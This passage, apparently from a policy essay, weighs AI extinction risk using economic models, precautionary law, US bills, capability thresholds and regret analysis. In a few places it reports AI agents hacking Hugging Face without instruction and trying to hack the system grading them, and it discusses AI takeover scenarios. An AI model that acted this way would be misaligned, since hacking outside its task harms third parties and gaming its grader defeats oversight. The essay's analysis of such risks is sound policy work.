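Under the same formula, utility can never exceed 7. It is 6 today, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all six units. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction in exchange for instant unlimited wealth. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. That growth would provide half of the possible gain, after discounting, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

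When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited wealth. Beckstead and Thomas described this recklessness about gains. Jones finds it unappealing and notes that many economists use values of η above 1.

### When AI also prolongs life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI. In this model, AI can also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

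| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra wealth soon brings people close to the ceiling on utility, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way. The model adds a 1% annual death rate to a 1% annual discount rate on future utility. Halving deaths therefore lowers the total rate from 2% to 1.5% and raises the value of a constant life from 50 years of utility to about 67. People should accept a 25% risk of extinction for that improvement, even if AI did not raise consumption.

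Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cut-off. With η = 2 and unlimited wealth, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not prolong life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Part of this rise comes from assuming that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In an example Jones gives without such growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

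A later LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, suggests smaller benefits. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5%, with only a one-in-ten chance that it will reach 10%. With life expectancies of 95 and 85 years and growth of 5% and 2%, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 9% at η = 2. Even this cut-off is generous, because the model assumes that benefits the experts expect only decades from now will arrive sooner.

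Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower the cut-offs. The models also leave out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer.

### Waiting, for the sake of people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when, rather than whether, to develop superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If existing people have 40 years left on average, and success would give them 400, then developing superintelligence raises their expected years of life as long as the risk of extinction is below 90%. Bostrom's own models also account for the diminishing value of extra years,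 and they still often support accepting a high risk.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose that 1% of people die each year, success would prevent most of these deaths, and AI currently has an 80% chance of turning out safe. On average, a year's delay then deprives about 0.8% of the population of a much longer life, so safety research must raise the chance of success by at least 0.8 percentage points to make the delay worthwhile. Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment under many of the assumptions he considers. He accepts that other medical advances could justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

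Counting future people would also favour waiting, because a delay would do them very little harm and extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom says in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this perspective would matter to an overall judgement but that he left it for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and regards the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65.

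*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, since they could lead a reckless developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

### Very low cut-offs, and where they come from

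*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends Jones's approach to an AI that takes over economic and political decisions. It assumes growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and up to 40% with one. An AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone immediately, and one that starts with good goals might cause extinction later if people cannot correct its goals as circumstances change.

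With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner in the model should accept at most a 45% risk of immediate extinction when η is 1. The limit falls to 0.28% when η is 1.5 and to about 0.001% when η is 2. The paper's text misstates the 0.28% figure as 0.0028%.

Most of that fall comes from an assumption about today's standard of living. The model assigns zero utility to both death and life at subsistence level. The published cut-offs are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, as if a person who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With η = 2, people already have 99.998% of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

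Using Jones's value of life in the same model greatly changes the results for η above 1.

| η | Growiec and Prettner's cut-off | Cut-off if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Their near-total rejection of risk at η = 2 is therefore unconvincing. But they also point out that the decision may rest with a few political leaders or company heads, who may be much less risk-averse than the public. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

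### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also compares AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

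If people spend a share s of their income on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Effectiveness falls as spending rises, so Jones's full model replaces the fixed figure with

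δ(s) = δ₀ · [1 − φ(1 − exp(−ks))].

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. φ is the share of this risk that spending could ever remove, and k measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With η = 2 and no value placed on future generations, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

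| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, typically those with a very small risk or ineffective spending. With one future generation the same size as today's population, the average rose to 18.4%, and the proportion of runs with a best share of zero fell to 15%.

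These shares appear too high for the value of life Jones uses. In the baseline, ten years of spending totals about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years of consumption. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but compares it with a value of life in single years.

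With the same units throughout, the best share is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%. A higher initial risk of 5% over the decade would justify spending 8.3% of GDP, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%. The model can therefore still support Jones's conclusion at the levels of risk that the more worried experts estimate, but not at his baseline of 1%.

Future generations could matter more than all these details. If each of the 10^28 future people in Newberry's pessimistic estimate counts equally, the model's optimal safety spending would be more than 99.9999% of income, even with the corrected units. Nobody could live on the rest, so the model is no longer a usable guide to spending.

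### Inputs that nobody can defend

In the regulator's table, Proceed has a higher expected value than Stop when p is below 10/(10 + L), so Jones's cut-offs of 4.9% and 29% correspond to losses L of about 194 and 24. The regulator's range for p, from 0.1% to 10%, includes values on both sides of 4.9% but lies entirely below 29%. If the regulator knew that AI would halve the death rate, it could therefore choose between Proceed and Stop without narrowing the range.

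The disagreement between forecasters and specialists changes the decision at some cut-offs but not others. At a cut-off of 4.9%, the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% favours AI and the concerned group's 20% favours stopping. At 29%, both favour AI. AI's potential medical benefits may matter more to the decision than which group is right about the danger.

For a single all-or-nothing risk, expected utility depends only on the average probability, so an analyst could take a weighted average of the two groups' estimates. Equal weights give about 10%, but giving the sceptics nine tenths of the weight gives about 2%, which is on the other side of 4.9%. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend either set of weights.

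Breaking the risk into steps does not solve this. Growiec and Prettner calculate the chance of doom from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that people cannot later correct goals that started out right. If all four are 50%, the chance of doom is 19%. Someone equally ignorant who treated doom as a single event might have said 50%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four steps, and chose illustrative values to match well-known estimates of the total.

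The spending model also needs an estimate of how much risk money can remove. Jones allows for uncertainty by drawing this estimate from a wide range, but averaging the best spending shares from many runs does not give the best choice for someone who must decide before knowing which run is correct. Suppose spending has a 10% chance of working as in Jones's baseline and otherwise does nothing. In his original model, the average of the best shares is then about 1.6% of GDP, but a planner who does not know whether spending works should spend nothing.

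All these models also leave out futures that are worse than death. In Jones's formula with η = 2, the utility of life becomes negative once consumption falls below a seventh of today's level, and it has no lower bound. His models never reach consumption that low because consumption only grows while people are alive, and Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption stays above subsistence. An AI that kept people alive in extreme deprivation would cause a greater loss than extinction, and if the distribution of possible deprivation had a fat enough tail, expected utility would again be minus infinity.

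## Precaution, regret and thresholds in AI policy

Jones's models require a probability of extinction, but governments have to make AI policy without an agreed one. Most policy proposals depend on a decision rule, though few name it. One way to identify the rule is to ask what would change an advocate's mind. An advocate who would drop a proposed ban after learning that the chance of disaster is one in a billion is using expected value or a threshold, while one who would still support it is using something close to maximin.

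### A legal duty to take precautions

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument has four premises:

- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and is not limited to the environment.
- It covers threats of serious or irreversible damage, even when scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.
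- So many AI experts are alarmed that AI counts as such a threat.
- The principle requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law. Treaties on the ozone layer, climate, chemicals and biotechnology include it, but a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general law.

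The second and third premises set a low threshold for evidence. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also cite small island states, which said during the 1991 climate negotiations that they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

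For the fourth premise, they rely on cases about diligence. The 2011 opinion required states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage by the mining companies they sponsor. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess industrial risks seriously and inform the public. The paralysis objection does not apply to a duty of this kind, because a state can investigate the dangers of banning AI as well as those of allowing it. But the duty does not determine which measure the state should choose.

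Druzin and colleagues also defend a much stronger duty, which would require developers to prove that their products are safe because developers hold most of the relevant information. In their view, states should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden.

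In the regulator's table, the stronger duty means choosing Stop for the foreseeable future. It also fails Steel's consistency test if the technology might be needed to prevent another disaster, because nobody fully understands the possible harms of a ban either. The weaker duty is easier to defend legally and logically.

### Approval before release

In the United States, most of the 2026 proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who has to prove what.

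A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

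In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three later proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| House shutdown bill (July) | Shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm | Capability threshold |
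| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care, plus power to block models | Expected value, plus a threshold |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Left to the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Limit on speed |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Precaution, with the burden of proof on developers |

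A duty of care works much like an expected-value rule in American courts, which often judge negligence by a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under that formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. A court would therefore need a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can agree on.

Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act's sponsor, makes a precautionary argument for acting now in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He points out that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and failed to deal with foreign interference online. He accepts that AI offers great benefits, but thinks recent losses of control are early signs of worse to come. His argument resembles Steel's historical one, and supports regulating early more than it supports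 any particular standard of approval.

That standard would determine how cautious the MONITOR Act is. If developers had to prove safety as strictly as the Wingspread Statement can be read to require, the licence would amount to a ban. If they only had to pass tests for known dangers, most models might qualify. A licensing agency can avoid paralysis by considering the harm from a refusal, but it may find this hard because that harm is less visible than the harm from a bad approval. For example, with medicines, people who die for lack of a new drug usually never learn that a refusal affected them.

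Approval before release can also miss dangers that arise before anybody applies for a licence, since a developer could use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

### Calls for a halt

Some critics want governments to stop AI development altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can't see a hand in front of their face. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop.

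A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h shortens it by about 70%. This helps a driver heading towards a cliff only if the edge is visible from some distance away. The case for halting AI development rather than slowing it therefore depends on whether AI will give clear warnings before it causes a catastrophe, and on whether others would also stop.

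The best-known argument for a halt is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right that extinction is close to certain, almost every decision rule favours Stop, including expected value, so their argument does not need a precautionary rule. Precaution matters for people who find the argument plausible but unproven and must decide whether that is enough to justify a treaty.

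*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* offers a way to check such a decision. Its method requires a written account of why the decision makers' understanding is good enough. The account must show that:

- the argument is logically sound;
- it is tied to evidence;
- its simplifications are true enough for the decision;
- it fits what other sources say, or explains why it does not.

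The decision maker then has to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

The researchers tried the method on a robotics company's choice of an AI coding agent and on the book's argument. A company can measure much of what matters about a coding agent, but the evidence about superintelligence may consist of structural and theoretical arguments, so the decision maker has to test those arguments. They also note that an inability to understand very advanced AI may itself be useful to know. They designed tests for decision makers but have not yet tried them on anyone.

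The method can expose a weak argument, but it does not determine whether governments should sign a treaty on superintelligence. Its effect depends on which option has to meet the standard. Development continues in the meantime if governments require a deep understanding of superintelligence before they sign, but stops if they require it before anyone builds superintelligence. Applying the same standard to both options is fairer, but if neither meets it, governments still don't know which to choose.

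### From an unknown probability to a capability trigger

AI developers mostly use thresholds based on what a model can do, because they can test that but cannot measure the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. They start with a disaster, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and work out what help a model would have to provide. They decide in advance which safeguards a model able to give that help will need, and then test models for that ability.

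The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of model capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes, and needs safeguards during development too.

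The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes this approach part of a regulatory system. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on their models' capabilities and say which they consider acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, partly because tests can understate what a model can do. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

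A capability trigger combines two of the threshold rules. A developer may ignore the danger below the trigger, as under a de minimis cut-off, but must add safeguards above it however valuable the model is, as under a lexical threshold. Sunstein cites some evidence that people like mixed rules of this kind. In experiments on how to distribute goods, most participants wanted to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, and he thinks a similar approach to precautions is very plausible.

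The main drawback of a capability threshold is that its trigger is not tied directly to the risk. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, its safeguards block 99% of attempts, and 1% of the remaining attempts succeed. If ten people try each year, the yearly chance of disaster is about 0.1%. If 1,000 try, it is about 10%. The same capability can therefore produce risks at opposite ends of the regulator's range.

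Capability also differs from a tendency to misuse it. Druzin and colleagues distinguish between losing control of an AI and giving it the wrong goals, and in their account the worst outcome requires both. A test of hacking skill does not show whether a model will hack something without permission. The Hugging Face incident involved such unauthorised hacking. The European code requires companies to include capabilities in their tiers, but including tendencies is optional.

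### When a model passes the test

A capability trigger turns regulation into a problem of misclassification. When L = 1,000 in the regulator's table, adding safeguards to a safe model adds 3 to the loss, while releasing a dangerous model without them adds 900. The added loss from a missed danger is therefore 300 times that from a false alarm.

Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The next table shows what the regulator should do when a model passes.

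| Chance of danger before the test | Chance after a pass | Best act after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | Proceed |
| 1% | 0.11% | Proceed |
| 10% | 1.2% | Safeguards |

Passing the test justifies Proceed only if the probability of danger was below about 3.1% before the test. At L = 10,000 this threshold falls to 0.32%, and if L has no limit, no test that can miss a danger is good enough. Interpreting the result therefore still requires the probability of danger, which the trigger was supposed to replace.

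Failing the test also justifies a stronger response than most frameworks provide for. If the chance of danger was 1% before the test, a failure raises it to about 15%, and Stop is then better than Safeguards. A developer who responds only by adding safeguards is assuming that they work better than in the table, or that the possible loss is smaller.

A developer can deal with part of this problem by changing the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, although it had not shown that the model had done so. This rule applies precaution to the decision about when to add safeguards, and a developer can afford it because the safeguards cost far less than a halt would.

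### The regret of haste and the regret of delay

Releasing a dangerous AI too early could cause an unlimited loss. Whether the same is true of delay depends on what the delay prevents.

The most certain losses from delay are medical and economic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would have prevented half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. By the reasoning in Bostrom's example, the delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

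These losses grow with the length of the delay but are bounded for any fixed delay. If delay causes no other losses and L is unbounded, delaying has the smaller maximum regret.

A rival's lead is harder to assess. Amodei argues that if democratic countries do not build AI, authoritarian states will. Suppose the technology is dangerous and L is 1,000. If other countries would also stop, the payoffs are the same as before. If they would build it anyway, Stop no longer prevents the disaster, but a country that had developed AI carefully might be able to use it to defend itself against the others' AI. In the next table, this defence prevents half of the damage.

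| Act | Rivals would also stop | Rivals would build it anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safeguards | −100 | −500 | 100 |
| Stop | 0 | −1,000 | 500 |

Minimax regret selects Safeguards. If careful development prevented only 5% of the damage from rivals, the largest regret under Stop would be 50, and the rule would select Stop instead. The choice switches at 10%, because Safeguards fails to prevent 10% of the damage in the other state. Once L is above 100, its size does not affect the choice.

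A rival's determination to build AI is not enough to make stopping a mistake under minimax regret, because the rival might cause the same disaster whatever the regulator does. Supporters of building AI before rivals do must show that a careful leader could prevent much of the harm. Amodei says that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But if the regulator were certain that rivals would continue and that no defence would work, stopping would achieve nothing and would give up any gains if the technology turned out to be safe.

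AI might also prevent an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic. As in the earlier table with a third state, Safeguards then has a smaller maximum regret than Stop if the loss from lacking the technology could be at least a tenth of the loss from releasing it. People who treat the danger from AI as unlimited and the danger of going without it as a modest economic cost are assuming the answer, as are people who do the reverse.

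### Can a delay be reversed?

A delay is more attractive if the regulator can end it. Suppose the regulator can wait a year, with a loss of 1 if the technology is safe, while research establishes for certain whether it is dangerous. The regulator can then choose correctly between Proceed and Stop, so the largest regret from waiting is 1. In the original two-state table at L = 1,000, the largest regret is 10 for Stop, 100 for Safeguards and 1,000 for Proceed.

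If the research reveals nothing, the regulator gains nothing by waiting a year. Amodei makes this point about the 2023 calls for a pause. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI, so they could have done little with the extra time. He says current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believes that one or two more years of research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

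A pause might also become permanent, perhaps because officials never find the evidence convincing enough to end it. The largest regret from pausing would then rise from 1 to 10, the same as for Stop. This is still far below 100, so the risk of a permanent pause is a strong objection to pausing only if going without the technology could itself lead to a very large loss.

Releasing a model may be harder to reverse than delaying it. Druzin and colleagues point out that governments can monitor the production of nuclear weapons, while AI is software that anyone with enough computing power can run. They conclude that humanity may have only one chance to get this right. This is a good reason to be more careful about release than about delay, unless a rival could use the delay to gain an irreversible lead.

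### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei's proposals resemble Safeguards in the regulator's table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he also wants AI companies to slow down, and proposes laws based on five principles:

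- required risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- independent evaluators inside companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- a controlled pace for the most advanced models.

The speed limit would cover a gap left by approval before release by making a company that has trained a model that advances the frontier wait before using it to help develop better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

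A waiting period is an unusual threshold because applying it doesn't require measuring a risk or a capability, beyond deciding which models advance the frontier. It works only if evaluators can find the important problems in time and have the power to act on them.

Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risk of disaster from AI very small, though never zero, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the regulator's table, the chance of danger is fixed and safeguards reduce only the damage. Suppose instead that careful development leaves the loss, L, at 1,000 but makes it less likely. With a gain of 7 if all goes well, careful development is better than stopping only if the remaining risk is below 0.7%. At L = 10,000, the risk has to be below 0.07%. If stopping had an expected loss of 20, perhaps because rivals would take the lead, a risk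 of up to 2.7% would be acceptable at L = 1,000.

Amodei is right that the risk depends on what people do. But his argument requires either a rough estimate of how much careful development can reduce the risk, or strong evidence that stopping development is dangerous too.

He bases the urgency of his plan partly on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad goals could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident supports his view that AI can give warnings before a catastrophe, though it does not show that every serious danger will come with a warning.

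Häggström finds the plan hopelessly weak. On learning that Anthropic would wait only 14 days, he wrote that he should have described it as slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach the critical level. Six of Anthropic's voluntary waits would add 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which could roughly achieve Amodei's aim as long as older models did not continue the same research during each wait.

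Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside the company.

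A company's commercial interest in the plan gives the government a good reason to draw up its own list of options, though it does not make the plan wrong. Under minimax regret, adding or removing an option can change the choice, and a company that benefits from a moderate pace would prefer a list that makes this pace look like the natural compromise.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Sunstein thinks the danger from AI may be a real case of Knightian uncertainty. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. He considers it arbitrary to assume that all possibilities are equally likely. He is also wary of the argument that AI must be safe because earlier technologies did not cause disasters.

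But he does not conclude that governments should abandon cost-benefit analysis. If they know the range of possible results, they can use *breakeven analysis*, which asks how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits. Banning it would be a mistake, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall.

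The same method can apply to extinction. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of its cost, $600 trillion. At that figure, an approval system costing $50 billion a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by one in 12,000. A halt costing $2 trillion a year, about 2% of world output, would have to lower it by one in 300. People who disagree widely about the total risk may find it easier to agree on whether a particular measure could reduce it that much.

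Breakeven analysis stops working when both the costs and the benefits could be almost anything. Sunstein gives the example of a technology whose costs range from nothing to human extinction and whose benefits range from nothing to $2 trillion or more. The regulator can then only roughly compare the options' possible gains and losses. If two options have similar worst cases, Sunstein would choose the one with the much better best case, and if they have similar best cases, the one with the much milder worst case. Advanced AI is a difficult case because releasing it may lead to either the best or the worst outcome.

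Phillips-Robins would start with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, including the possibility of a fat tail. If an agency's numbers depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, it should also explain convincingly, in words, how the loss could happen and why the policy would help. He argues that having to give reasons improves decisions and makes officials easier to hold to account. He also wants agencies to report on catastrophic risks each year and not to ignore a risk merely because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold.

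He also argues against taking enormous estimates at face value. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the calculation. Suppose that the effects of most policies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the typical error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 1 should then lead us to expect an effect of 0.5, while larger estimates should lead us to expect smaller effects, 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.01 for an estimate of 100.

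This result depends on the thin tail of the normal distribution. If true effects follow a power law with an index of 1, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, the expected true effect is about 60% of any large estimate, so enormous claims remain enormous after the correction. Phillips-Robins's argument works well against a stranger's wild promise, but it can't settle a dispute about AI that is partly about how thick the tail is.

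His requirement for a written explanation is useful in either case. Supporters of a halt would have to explain how other countries would comply, supporters of a slower pace what researchers would learn in the extra time, and developers why a model that passed their tests is safe. But when the numbers and the explanation conflict, the official still has to decide which to trust.
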